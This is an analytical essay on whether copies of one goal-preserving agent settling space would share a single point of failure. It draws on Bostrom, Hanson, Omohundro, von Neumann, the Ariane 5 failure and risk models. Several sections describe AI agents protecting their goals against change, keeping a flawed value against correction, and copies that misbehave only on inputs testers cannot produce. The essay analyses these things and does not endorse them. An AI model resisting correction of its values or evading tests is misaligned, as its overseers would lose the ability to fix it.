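# Copies of one goal-preserving agent as a distributed single point of failure

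## What does it mean for one agent to exist as many copies?

A coordinating agent is a single decision-maker that governs the settlement of space everywhere it reaches. Some writers on the far future propose such an agent because they expect independent settlers to race for unclaimed stars and waste much of what they reach in the process. A single headquarters could not run settlements thousands or millions of light-years apart, so the agent would have to exist as many instances, or physically separate running copies, that all have the same goals and take deliberate measures to keep them.

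Spreading copies far apart helps against local disasters, such as an exploding star, which can destroy one copy and leave the rest unharmed, but it doesn't help against a mistake made in the goals before the first copy left, because every copy has that mistake. Engineers see the same problem in much smaller machines, where a backup built like the original sometimes fails at the same time.

### The singleton

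The general idea behind the coordinating agent comes from *What is a Singleton?* (2005) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who borrowed the word from set theory, where a singleton is a set with one member. Bostrom's singleton is a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". It can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. A singleton must have no rivals within reach, so a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies existed. Several singletons could share one universe if they were too far apart to affect one another.

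Under this definition, a singleton need not be one machine or occupy one place. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that no other power could thwart. Bostrom also counts cases with no central authority. If every advanced culture came to hold fundamentally the same values, those values together with the people who held them would be an "agency" in the intended sense. So would a moral code whose followers favour fellow followers until everyone else has an incentive to join. A singleton can contain a great variety of agents with conflicting aims, as a liberal democracy does, and a machine singleton might even increase its internal diversity on purpose if that served its goals.

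The coordinating agent is a narrow case of this broad idea. Its instances form one agent because they make decisions based on the same goals, much as the converged cultures do, and they do not have to be in contact. Bostrom's wider definition does not specify whether they must be alike in any other way.

### The race that it should prevent

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) modelled a colonization race, an uncoordinated competition for unclaimed resources in which settlers burn resources to arrive first. Small ships ("seeds") land at places with usable resources ("oases", such as stars), grow colonies there and send out more seeds. Each oasis goes to whoever lands first, since it is hard to see how anyone could enforce property rights against ships moving at a good fraction of the speed of light. The colonists may start out with different preferences, but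 those who stop to build something lasting fall behind, and the descendants of the fastest take over the frontier. The winning strategy at the leading edge maximizes *x*/*T*, the distance a seed flies divided by the time from one generation's landing to the next, subject to *G* ≥ 1, where *G* is the expected number of seeds that a colony delivers alive to the next region. The maximum lies at *G* = 1, because if colonies had more than one surviving successor each, some could give up the surplus for speed and pull ahead. So each oasis grows a large crop of seeds, and on average all but one of them die. Hanson compared the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

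The prediction depends on selection acting over many generations, which Hanson gets by assuming short hops. *Eternity in six hours* instead describes launches from one origin to a very large number of galaxies. *Space races* adds the caveat that such long-range settlement involves few generations and limited resources, so evolutionary pressure has less effect, although competition among the settlers might still change their strategies. Hanson did not treat the race as inevitable either, since in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) the behaviour of our descendants depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

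A singleton is the obvious candidate for that coordination, and Bostrom cites Hanson's model when listing the problems a singleton could solve. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) gives the fuller argument. A local power that spends resources on anything other than growth loses ground to powers that do not, so restraint by one power only changes who wins. A singleton has no outside competitors, so its restraint is not selected against in competition between powers.

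Whatever restrains the settlers would have to be on board when they leave. In a mailing-list message about the model, *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Hanson noted that the resources needed to catch settlers who slip ahead of the wave grow roughly exponentially with their lead, so police who set out after them have little chance.

### Why copies, and why the same goals

Light takes a little over four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun and about two and a half million years to reach Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, so an instance in Andromeda that asked home for instructions would wait about five million years for an answer. Bostrom regarded the question of how a singleton could enforce its laws over such distances without disintegrating as "at root a technical problem". He suggested giving every colonizer a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws, one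 of which would require the same desire in all progeny. Standards for checking the progeny would rise as technology improved, so that the probability of defection approached zero. A singleton could postpone settlement until it was able to do this.

Sending copies of the agent itself is the most direct version of Bostrom's proposal. An instance with the agent's own goals needs no orders, because it would choose what the agent would have chosen with the same information. Instances will still act differently from one another, since they will be in different places and face different problems. Their goals, however, must stay constant. The danger is drift, an unplanned change in an instance's goals after copying. An instance that drifted far enough would compete with the agent to settle space, and it would have a head start.

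In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) argued that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions, the numerical scores by which they rank outcomes, without anyone telling them to. An agent can judge a proposed change to its goals only by its present goals. After the change, its future self would work for something else, so less of what it now wants would come about, and the agent would therefore see the change as a loss. In the transcript of *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro gives the example of a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books, through a mutation or an arsonist's suggestion. Although the later agent would be content with its new goal, the earlier one has a strong reason to stop the change, because its successor would act against what it wanted. The deliberate measures an agent takes to keep its goals from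 changing are called goal preservation. The same reasoning applies to an instance bound for another galaxy, which is a future self that nobody can call back.

The argument for goal preservation does not cover every possible agent. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes it by giving each action two parts, one that affects the world and one that selects the utility function the agent will use at the next step. In the paper's example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug in its interface that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. The swap gets a perfect score if the agent rates the future by the function it will hold by then, but not if it uses its current function, because after the swap it would no longer try to win at chess. The paper concludes that the ability to self-modify is harmless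 if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of modifying itself and evaluates them with its current utility function. Some common learning algorithms do not meet these conditions. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), "model-free" learners do not evaluate the consequences with their current utility function, since they do not work by evaluating predicted futures, and Q-learning, a standard method, does not anticipate the consequences of self-modification. High intelligence alone therefore does not ensure goal preservation, and designers would have to get it right.

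Omohundro also allowed for three cases in which even a well-built agent would change its goals. Its utility function might refer to its own stored contents. The function might take up so much storage that deleting unused parts became worthwhile. Or the agent might come to value revenge even when it harms the agent itself, and show others this preference to deter attack. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) develops a similar exception, in which an agent changes its goals because other agents will then treat it in ways that better serve its original ones. The exceptions that involve other agents matter less for a singleton, which has no rival to deter or placate unless it meets an alien civilization. So the case for expecting goal preservation is, if anything, stronger for a singleton than for an agent among equals. An agent that wants to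 keep its goals could still fail to do so, and whether instances could store their goals without error for billions of years is a separate engineering question.

### How many copies can fail together

Keeping copies far apart is an excellent defence against local accidents, which are losses whose cause lies in one place, such as a collision or a hardware fault. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) describes a scenario in which an institution stores its values at many locations, so that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could wipe them all out.

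The arithmetic behind this defence assumes that one instance's failure does not change the probability that another fails. If each instance has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in some period, the chance that two both fail is one in a million, and the chance that three all fail is one in a billion. Multiplying the probabilities no longer works if several instances can fail for one shared reason, which is called a common-cause failure. Suppose the three instances also share a fault that has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of disabling all of them. The chance of losing all three is then about one in ten thousand, and adding a thousand more instances with the same fault would not reduce the risk below that.

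Instances of one agent could share two kinds of fault. A design flaw is an error in how the agent pursues its goals, and it makes the agent fail by its own standard. A value flaw is an error in the goals themselves, so the agent meets its own standard while failing ours. For example, an agent's makers might want it to fill a galaxy with flourishing life. If it miscalculates the strength of its habitats and they collapse, it has a design flaw. If it counts only bacteria as flourishing life and fills the galaxy with them, it has a value flaw, and by its own standard it has no reason to regret the result.

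Omohundro's argument implies that the second fault, a flaw in the agent's values, is harder to repair than the first, a flaw in its design. The agent has a motive to find and fix a design flaw, because the flaw makes it worse at achieving its goal, but it will want to protect a value flaw, which it regards as simply its goal. Greater intelligence would not necessarily prevent this. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that, with some caveats, more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal.

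A single point of failure is one element whose failure brings down the whole system. It is usually a physical object, such as the only bridge into a town, but in the coordinating agent it is the shared design or the shared goal, which has no location. Bostrom acknowledged among the drawbacks of singletons that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad. A singleton has no neighbours and so lacks the checks that exist among separate states, where a ruinous government may lose out to its competitors or face invasion, its people may emigrate, and its reformers can point to better societies next door.

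### The two guidance units of Ariane 5

The first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, on 4 June 1996, shows a common-cause failure in a system that had a backup. The rocket carried two inertial reference systems, which measured its attitude and movement. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the two units had identical hardware and software. One was active and the other ran alongside it on standby, so that the on-board computer could switch over immediately if the active unit failed.

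Engineers had reused the Ariane 4 software almost unchanged. One routine aligned the units before lift-off and served no purpose afterwards, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because of a requirement left over from Ariane 4. It calculated a value related to horizontal velocity, which Ariane 5 built up much faster than Ariane 4. The value became too large when the software tried to convert it to a 16-bit integer, which can hold at most 32,767. The engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error and had protected four. They left this one unprotected because they believed it was physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

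The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error. The standby unit shut down first. The active unit hit the same error in the next data cycle, 72 milliseconds later, and the on-board computer had no working unit to switch to. It read the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to full deflection. The rocket veered, aerodynamic forces tore the boosters away from the main stage, and the self-destruct system fired. *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's summary of the findings, reports that the rocket lost all guidance 30 seconds after lift-off.

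Neither unit's hardware had failed. The Board traced the shutdown rule to the Ariane programme's habit of planning only for random hardware failures. The rule makes sense for those failures, because a faulty unit should hand over to a healthy one. But both units ran the same software, so the same error shut them down in turn, and it would have shut down a third identical unit too. ESA's corrections therefore focused on the software and the tests. Engineers were to stop the alignment routine after lift-off, remove the automatic shutdown and test the electronics on simulations of real trajectories, which nobody had done with the Ariane 5 flight path.

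The comparison with far-apart instances is imperfect because the two units shared a flight as well as a program, so they received the number that made them fail at almost the same time. Instances in different galaxies might encounter the trigger for a design flaw millions of years apart, and some might never encounter it. A flaw in the agent's values would affect every instance without a shared trigger, because each one acts on its goals from the day it arrives.

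Spreading the instances over space keeps them from failing together because they share a location, but they can still fail together because they share a design and goals. The agent cannot simply remove this second dependence, since shared goals were supposed to keep its instances from racing one another. Letting the instances differ might make their failures more independent, but it might also make them competitors again.

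## Can the copies keep the same goals for billions of years?

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman think the copies could probably keep the same goals for billions of years if the agent cared enough to devote the necessary resources to it. Their *AGI and Lock-in* describes an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. Once it had no serious rivals, such an institution could pursue any of a wide variety of values for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. If it spread into space, it would effectively be a coordinating agent.

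To keep its goal, the agent has to keep the stored record of that goal intact, correctly run the computations that use it, and keep interpreting it the same way in unforeseen situations. The case that the agent can do this is much stronger for storage and computation, where mathematicians have worked out how errors behave, than for interpretation.

### Storing the goal

Digital memory mostly fails one bit at a time, as when a cosmic ray turns a 0 into a 1. The simplest protection is to keep several copies, compare them regularly and reset any copy that disagrees with the majority. Suppose an instance keeps five copies of a bit, and each has a 0.001 probability of flipping before the next repair. The majority is wrong only if at least three copies flip in the same interval. There are ten ways to choose three copies out of five, so the probability is about 10 × 0.001³, or one in 100 million,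 which is 100,000 times lower than for a single copy.

A one in 100 million chance of a wrong majority in each repair interval is still too high for an agent with billions of years ahead of it. With daily repairs, a billion years contains about 365 billion intervals, so the majority would go wrong about 3,650 times. A few more copies solve this, because each extra pair cuts the probability of a wrong majority by a factor of about 280. With eleven copies, the chance of at least one wrong majority in a billion years is about one in 6,000.

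Better error-correcting codes need less space than plain repetition. According to the noisy-channel theorem in information theory, a fixed proportion of extra storage can make the probability of error in a sufficiently long message as small as desired, under certain assumptions about the noise.

A commenter on an online forum noted that with any fixed amount of redundancy, an error becomes likely over a long enough period. The commenter asked how much longer a petabyte of data (about 8 × 10¹⁵ bits) would have to be to keep the chance of an error over a billion years below 1%. Finnveden answered with a deliberately crude scheme that stores each bit several times and resets all copies of each bit to the majority value once a day. The assumed error rate, 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per bit per day, came from a figure for ordinary working memory, which is probably less reliable than long-term storage.

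| Stored bits per bit of data | Chance that a given bit of data flips within a billion years | Result for a petabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | Almost every bit has flipped at least once |
| 3 | About 2 in 10 billion | A million or so errors |
| 5 | About 1 in 10²⁰ | A 99.99% chance of no error at all |

Surviving larger accidents, such as an earthquake that smashes a drive, requires separate stores in different places. Finnveden assumed five stores, each with a 0.1% chance of being lost on any day and each replaced within a day. The chance that at least one is working at every moment for a billion years is then about 99.96%. At five petabytes each, the stores hold 25 petabytes in total.

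The scheme works only for data on hardware that somebody maintains. No code can recover data from a magnetic drive that has lost its magnetism, so the instance has to keep supplying power and replacing worn parts. The commenter also wondered whether devoting 24/25 of all storage to redundancy would handicap a civilization against its competitors, and whether even a singleton might accept some risk of drift in exchange for ten times the storage. Finnveden replied that only a few crucial files would need so much protection, such as the minds of a few decision-makers. A singleton with easily satisfied values could spare the storage, and one with insatiable values would worry about losing the resources of space to drift. But an agent that cared less about the distant future than about the present might accept the risk, so how well an agent preserves its goal depends partly on what the goal is.

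No memory of fixed size keeps its contents forever. *Reliable Computation with Cellular Automata* (Gács, 1986) points out that *n* unreliable memory cells can hold one bit for at most a time that grows exponentially with *n*. Doubling the number of cells roughly squares this limit, and a billion years falls well within it.

### Computing with the goal

An instance also has to use its goal to work out plans, which takes very long chains of operations. An error in one step becomes an input to the next. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), the mathematician John von Neumann gave the example of a memory circuit that makes a mistake with probability ε in each cycle. Each cycle multiplies the circuit's advantage over a coin toss by 1 − 2ε. If ε is 0.005, then after a thousand cycles the memory is right about 50.002% of the time, which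 makes it useless.

Von Neumann's remedy was to feed the same information to several identical machines and accept the result that most of them produce. The difficulty is that the component that takes the vote is unreliable too. If each of three machines is wrong with probability η, and the voting component malfunctions with probability ε, the probability that the final output is wrong is

η* = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

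The last bracket is the chance that at least two of the three machines are wrong. If ε is one-sixth or more, repeated rounds of computing and voting push the output towards being right only half the time. Below one-sixth, the error settles a little above ε, so voting components that fail 8% of the time give a final error of about 10%. The method stops errors from accumulating, but it cannot make the answer more reliable than the last component in the chain. It was also impractical, because the construction that von Neumann could prove correct roughly tripled the number of parts for every additional step. A calculation 160 steps deep would have needed more parts than the number of electrons then thought to be in the universe.

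A second design, which von Neumann called multiplexing, avoided both problems. Each message travels on a bundle of lines. If more than 93% of the lines carry a signal, the message is "yes", and if fewer than 7% do, it is "no". Anything in between is a malfunction. Special components push each bundle back towards unanimity before errors build up. With parts that fail 0.5% of the time, bundles of around 20,000 lines were enough for every case that interested von Neumann, but he judged them impractical with the technology of 1952.

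The extra computation needed for error correction grows slowly as the task gets larger. *AGI and Lock-in* describes a simple modern version in which the agent breaks a computation into parts, runs each part several times on different hardware and passes on the most common output. The chance of a wrong output falls exponentially with the number of runs *r*, roughly as *e*^(−*cr*) for some constant *c*. A computation of *w* operations then produces about *w* × *e*^(−*cr*) errors. To keep that number constant as *w* grows, *r* only has to grow in proportion to log *w*, so the total work is proportional to *w* log *w* instead of *w*. Going from 10²⁰ operations to 10⁴⁰ would roughly double the number of runs.

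Von Neumann had to assume that the wiring itself was free of errors, but an instance maintaining itself in another galaxy could not rely on that. Gács removed the assumption for a simple kind of computer, a row of identical cells that each read only their nearest neighbours and may err at any step. The organization that corrects errors exists only as software in the same cells, so errors can corrupt it too. Voting among neighbours does not seem to be enough, since it cannot remove two or more adjacent wrong cells. In Gács's construction, blocks of cells imitate single cells of the same kind, larger blocks imitate those blocks, and so on, and the whole hierarchy continually repairs itself. Gács proved that such a row can carry out arbitrarily large computations reliably. The proof covers temporary errors but not cells that break permanently, so the agent would still have to replace broken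 hardware.

These methods all need information in discrete units such as bits, because a continuous quantity has no fixed set of values to which a slight change can be corrected. Almost all current AI systems already run on discrete numbers, and a digital computer can simulate an analogue one as closely as required.

### Reading the goal in new situations

If an agent's goal were stored in one file, separate from the rest of its mind, correct storage and computation would be almost enough to preserve it, because the agent could learn anything without changing the file. *AGI and Lock-in* does not rely on this separation, because humans seem to store their values as a mixture of heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought. In a mind built that way, learning something new could also change the values, and settlers would have to keep learning to deal with unfamiliar planets and perhaps unfamiliar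 physics.

Written instructions would not help much either. The writers of the Bible, for example, did not record enough detail for anyone to work out what they would have thought about a dilemma created by modern technology. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose storing whole minds instead, as detailed emulations of human brains or as AI systems that have spent a long time discussing edge cases with the founders. The institution can then ask a stored mind when a hard question comes up.

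The stored mind is also the main protection against drift. For an important decision, the institution starts a fresh copy of the original, which has had no chance to change, and tells it only what it needs to judge the case. How a case is explained can affect the verdict, so the institution starts many copies and presents the evidence and arguments to them in different orders. The copies can comment on how to brief further copies, and afterwards they compare their conclusions. This could remove much of the arbitrariness, though not all of it.

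Routine work calls for lighter measures. If a job does not require a long memory, the institution can frequently reset the system to a well-tested state. If it does, supervisors who know less about the job can watch for dangerous actions, even if they cannot judge every choice. Many systems with slightly different backgrounds can also vote on a decision, which removes effectively random drift. Testing copies in simulated situations would catch more, but it would miss a system that behaved badly only when given an input that it could recognize and the testers could not produce, such as the factors of a published number too large for anyone to factor. The suggested safeguards are to supervise any system that receives such an input and to inspect its internal computations directly.

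Non-random drift is harder to deal with. Suppose some argument changes the values of every copy that understands it. A vote among those copies will then be unanimous, and the original version can serve as a fixed point of comparison only until someone explains the argument to it. Using supervisors who follow only part of the reasoning is a compromise, and it works less well as the gap between their knowledge and the copies' knowledge widens. After a billion years of discoveries, a fresh copy might need a very long briefing just to understand the question, and the briefing would have to come from systems that might themselves have drifted.

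*AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that some disagreements might have no resolution. A sufficiently cautious institution could choose an option that was safe though not the best, and train weak AI systems to recognize the troublesome argument so that no other system had to encounter it. It could also stop philosophical inquiry, which would keep even an incoherent set of values stable. The most extreme option is to stop technological and social change. This is one reason the paper expresses especially high confidence in stability for millions of years on Earth, where a stagnant civilization could survive. That option would be less useful to a coordinating agent, which has to develop interstellar travel before it can stagnate.

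Goal preservation could also fail from within, because any institution that thinks hard enough about ethics might end up behaving in much the same way, whatever values it started with. In that case, only institutions that refused to think about certain questions could keep their original values.

### When the concepts in a goal stop fitting the world

Some changes in an agent's knowledge affect what its goal means. An agent's ontology is its model of what exists and how it behaves. De Blanc (2011) explains in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* that when an agent replaces its ontology, its goal may no longer be well defined. For example, an agent that knows only classical physics might have the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined through the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are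 not fundamental or even clearly defined objects. Every bit of its stored goal is unchanged, but the agent can no longer tell which states of the world satisfy the goal. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

One way to avoid the crisis is to define the goal in terms of the agent's own sensory inputs, which stay the same when its theories change. De Blanc rejected this because an agent's builders want it to affect the world, and an agent that cares only about its inputs may find ways to manipulate them.

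De Blanc's alternative translates the goal into the new ontology. The agent starts with a utility function *U* on the states of the old ontology. It looks for a map φ that assigns each new state a probability distribution over old states, and scores the new state by the expected value of *U* under that distribution. To choose φ, the agent also looks for a map in the other direction, and adjusts both maps so that the two ontologies' predictions about the results of actions and the resulting observations match as closely as possible.

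De Blanc tried the method on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that there are five positions. The best map the program found matched each end of the old corridor to the same end of the new one, and split the new middle position almost evenly between the two old inner ones. The translated goal was still to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

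The same map gives a stranger result if the agent's goal was to stand in the third position from the left. The translated goal gives the full score to the fourth of the five positions and about half to the third. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the goal meant literally "third from the left" or "next to the right-hand end". The old goal did not distinguish between these readings because they picked out the same place in a corridor with four positions.

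De Blanc's search for a translation started from random values and found several local optima, maps that no small adjustment could improve, and de Blanc kept the best after ten runs. Having several optima matters more for many separated instances than for one, because two instances with the same stored goal and the same new physics could settle on different translations without any error in storage or computation. They could prevent this by agreeing on the exact search procedure beforehand. But the method, which de Blanc described as ad hoc, covers only models with a finite number of states, assumes that the agent's senses and means of action stay the same, and becomes too slow for large ontologies. An agent could instead start a fresh copy of its original mind and consult it, though that copy would face the same crisis as soon as it learned the new physics.

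### Galaxies out of contact

Within one solar system, or a few neighbouring ones, instances could compare copies and check one another's decisions. Across millions of light-years, each has to rely on its own redundancy. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that this is enough, because stronger error correction can make up for the vast distances and times. If every expedition leaves with stable values, each civilization could stay true to the original. Two civilizations that met later might have developed different procedures and rules of thumb for pursuing the goal, but they could settle those differences with algorithms that the agent had fixed before they parted and that both had preserved perfectly.

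Such rules would work well for disputes about method, but they might not settle disputes about the goal. Two instances with the same goal both want the better method to prevail, and a fixed procedure saves them from arguing. An instance that had drifted, however, might no longer want to follow the old rules, and two instances that had translated the goal differently might each think the rules supported its own reading. Most instances would never meet to discover such differences. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of space is expected to make all but the nearest few dozen galaxies unreachable. A cluster under a single institution would then have no outsiders to deal with.

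Hanson's model of the colonization race assumes "sufficient diversity or mutability of colonist values", because selection at the frontier needs differences to act on. Shulman argued in 2012 that the values of digital settlers need not be mutable. Living things mutate because they copy their genes imperfectly, whereas a machine can compare redundant copies and correct errors, so a meaningful change in its instructions would be many orders of magnitude rarer.

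Shulman has the better argument on copying errors, and Hanson presented the assumption only as one reasonable choice among several. But variation can also come from groups that leave with different goals, and error correction would preserve those differences as well as anything else. A coordinating agent removes that source of variation by being the only one to send settlers. Instances that start out the same will still have different experiences. *AGI and Lock-in* expects these to cause some variation, but not much, and relies on resets and tests to keep it small. Whether the selection Hanson describes begins among the instances therefore depends on interpretation, which is the weakest part of the case for preservation.

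Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman know of no credible objection to total stability, but they have no argument that rules out every source of drift. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. They think alien civilizations are the most likely thing to disrupt a stable society. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a reply to the philosopher William MacAskill, Hanson estimates that the first competition from other expanding civilizations is roughly a billion years away, and concludes that permanence is not really at issue.

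### Independent errors and shared ones

Voting, like spreading the copies apart, works only if the copies fail independently. Von Neumann could use the favourable formula for three machines only if their errors were independent. Otherwise the safe upper limit on the error is ε + 3η, where η is the limit for each machine and ε is the voting component's own error rate. This is larger than η, so the error could grow at every step. The multiplexed design therefore had to shuffle the lines in each bundle, because lines that branch from one source have the same errors. Von Neumann warned that without the shuffling, a machine with feedback might retain its errors and perpetuate them.

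Gács needed only a slightly weaker condition. Errors may be somewhat correlated, as long as the chance of errors at all of any *k* chosen places and times is at most *p*^*k*, where *p* is the limit for a single error. For five copies and a *p* of 0.001, the chance that all five fail together must be at most 10⁻¹⁵. A single cause with a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting all five would exceed that limit by a factor of a billion.

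Small hardware errors can fairly be assumed independent, since a cosmic ray that hits one chip doesn't affect a chip elsewhere. A meteor that hits the whole computer could damage all the copies in it at once, but keeping the copies far apart makes their errors independent again. If the goal was already wrong when the agent made the first copy, however, all five copies hold the same wrong bit and the vote is unanimous. Even if a cosmic ray flipped one of them to the value the makers intended, the next repair would change it back.

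Resetting an instance to its original version also restores the original mistake, even if the process gives someone a chance to notice it. If all these measures worked, an agent that counted only bacteria as flourishing life would still do so a billion years later in every galaxy it had reached.

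## Which failures would reach every copy, and how much would that matter?

A mistake made before the first copy left could reach every instance. A faulty update that home later broadcast to all of them would too, unless some declined to install it.

How much the shared failures matter depends partly on how we value the outcomes. An arrangement with a 5% chance of losing every galaxy loses as many on average as one that is certain to lose 5% of them. Losing everything at once is worse if surviving galaxies could have helped the rest, but the certain loss is worse if a single bad galaxy can wreck the others.

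### How each kind of failure spreads

| Failure | Instances it reaches | Do more instances help? | Does cutting off contact help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw present before copying | All | No | No |
| Flaw in an update sent to all | All that install it | Only if some don't install it | Yes |
| Flaw that needs a local trigger | Those that meet the trigger | Yes, if many never meet it | No |
| Local accident | Usually one | Yes | No |

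An instance can refuse an update, but not a flaw it was copied with. Suppose home broadcasts a new reactor design with an error that takes a thousand years to show. Home builds the reactor too, and sends out a warning when it runs into trouble. The warning travels no faster than the design did, so it reaches the other instances about a thousand years after the design. Those that built the reactor as soon as the design arrived are in trouble by then, while an instance that waits two thousand years before installing anything is safe. A goal-preserving agent would reject an update that openly changed its goals, so most bad updates would introduce design flaws. An argument that changed the values of every instance that understood it would be an exception.

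### Can a settlement protect itself by refusing contact?

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord concluded that settling other planets would help protect humanity but would be far from sufficient. Many people who write about human extinction have suggested that humanity would be safe once it had spread to other planets, and Ord agreed that this idea rests on a real statistical fact. If the number of settlements keeps growing and catastrophes strike them independently, humanity could well survive indefinitely. But many risks are correlated between planets. Disease, war, tyranny and the permanent adoption of bad values are somewhat more likely to strike one planet if they have struck another. Ord considered the correlation almost complete for a few risks: "if they affect one planet, they will likely affect all". These include AGI whose goals conflict with ours and vacuum collapse,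 a hypothetical change in the laws of physics that would spread from a single point.

Ord classed bad values as a partly correlated risk. This makes sense for planets with separate societies, since one may adopt a terrible ideology while its neighbour does not. But copies of one agent start with the same values, so their risk of bad values is as fully correlated as the risk of vacuum collapse.

In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Matthew Rendall (2024) accepted that Ord might be right about vacuum collapse but doubted the claim about AI. A hostile AI, a computer virus or an ideology that travels as a signal needs somebody to receive it. Some groups would settle new planets to get away from everyone else, whether for religious, moral or aesthetic reasons or to protect humanity from these risks, and they would work hard to prevent contact. Rendall admitted that some signals would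 get through. Even twentieth-century totalitarian states could not stop everyone from listening to foreign radio, and a superintelligence might be very good at tricking people into tuning in. But with enough settlements, humanity could have a long future even if only a minority held out.

A commenter on Rendall's post objected that a hostile AI would not need a receiver, because sending an automated killer probe is much easier than sending a human colony. Rendall replied that an attacker would need strange motives to go after hermits, and that defenders who could see the probe coming would have an advantage. The commenter was unconvinced by either point. A spacecraft can already reach Pluto in about ten years, and an AI that wants all available matter for computing has an ordinary motive for attacking an isolated colony. Rendall's point about distance is stronger between galaxies, where an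 attack takes millions of years to arrive.

None of this helps against a flaw that the settlers brought with them. An instance that switches off its receiver on arrival will still pursue the goals it left home with, and it would miss any repair that home might send.

In Rendall's argument, settlements survive because the settlers differ from the people they left, both in wanting to leave and in what they do afterwards. If one coordinating agent sends all the settlers, none of them will be dissenters of this kind. The agent could order some instances to ignore all messages, which would protect them from bad updates, but they would still be copies of the same agent and share any flaws it had when they were copied.

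### The chance of losing everything

A small model shows how a shared flaw limits the value of extra copies. Let *p* be the probability that a local accident destroys any one instance, and assume that these accidents are independent. Let *q* be the probability that the agent had a flaw before copying that ruins every instance. With *N* copies, everything is lost if the flaw exists, or if it doesn't and every instance has an accident of its own. The probability is

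*q* + (1 − *q*)*p*^*N*.

If *p* = 10% and *q* = 5%, figures chosen only to illustrate the formula, the chance of losing everything is 14.5% with one copy, just under 6% with two and 5.1% with three. It never falls below 5%, however many copies the agent makes. The second copy removes most of the risk from accidents, and after the third hardly any is left. With three copies, making each one ten times safer against accidents would barely change the result, whereas halving the chance of a shared flaw would lower it to 2.6%.

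Suppose the three copies were replaced with three agents that each had an independent 5% chance of a ruinous flaw. Each agent would be as likely to fail as a single copy was, at 14.5%, but the chance that all three fail would be 0.145³, or 0.3%, about one-seventeenth of the figure for three copies. It may not be possible to build agents whose flaws are independent, since separately written programs often share errors.

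A shared flaw is less dangerous if it needs a trigger, as the software error in Ariane 5 did. Suppose the flaw ruins an instance only under certain conditions, and each instance has an independent 50% chance of meeting them. The chance of losing every copy is then about 0.9% with three copies and about one in 8,000 with ten. In this case distance does protect the agent from its own mistake, because some instances never meet the conditions that would trigger it.

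These figures assume each risk occurs only once. *Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) analyzes repeated accidents when the survivors replace lost copies. If each copy has a fixed probability *µ* of disappearing in each period, any fixed number of copies will eventually all disappear in the same period. But the number of copies needs to grow only logarithmically to leave some chance of surviving forever, with log*ₐ*(*t*) copies at time *t* for any base *a* between 1 and 1/*µ*. With a 10% risk per period and a base of 5, that means nine copies after a million periods and thirteen after a billion.

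Sandberg and Armstrong also considered copies that are not fully independent. If half of the copies always survive or are lost together and the rest are independent, eight copies are as good as five independent ones. If all of them survive or are lost together, no number of copies is enough. Sandberg and Armstrong expect risks that affect every copy to dominate in practice, and once those risks dominate, adding copies brings no further benefit. One example is an error in the system that finds and replaces lost copies. Having several independent replacement systems would help, but those systems would also need a system to replace them.

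The agent either has a flaw in its original goals at launch or doesn't, so the 5% chance of such a flaw in the model doesn't grow over time. A recurring shared risk accumulates, and even one in a million per century would leave a 37% chance of surviving a million centuries.

### The same average with a different spread

The comparison between 5.1% and 0.3% favours independent agents, but it covers only the worst outcome. The other outcomes change too, so this comparison alone doesn't settle the matter.

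| Survivors out of three | Copies with a shared flaw risk | Agents with independent flaw risks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 69.3% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 23.1% | 31.8% |
| 1 | 2.6% | 5.4% |
| 0 | 5.1% | 0.3% |

Copies are more likely to lose everything and also more likely to keep everything. The expected share that survives is 85.5% in both columns, because each instance has an 85.5% chance of surviving and correlation between instances doesn't change the average.

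The difference in spread is clearer with a billion galaxies. Copies have a 95% chance of keeping about 90% of them and a 5% chance of keeping none. Independent agents are almost certain to keep about 85.5%, which is also the average for copies.

If each galaxy adds the same value regardless of what happens elsewhere, these figures alone give no reason to sacrifice anything for that predictability. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill (2025) call this kind of view linear, because it implies that the best achievable value rises in proportion to the resources civilization controls. They put the number of galaxies our civilization could affect at 20 billion. An ideal society confined to the Milky Way would then achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible, assuming the other galaxies would otherwise go to no great use. On a linear view, a guarantee that one galaxy will survive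 is therefore worth almost nothing compared with a slightly better chance of keeping them all.

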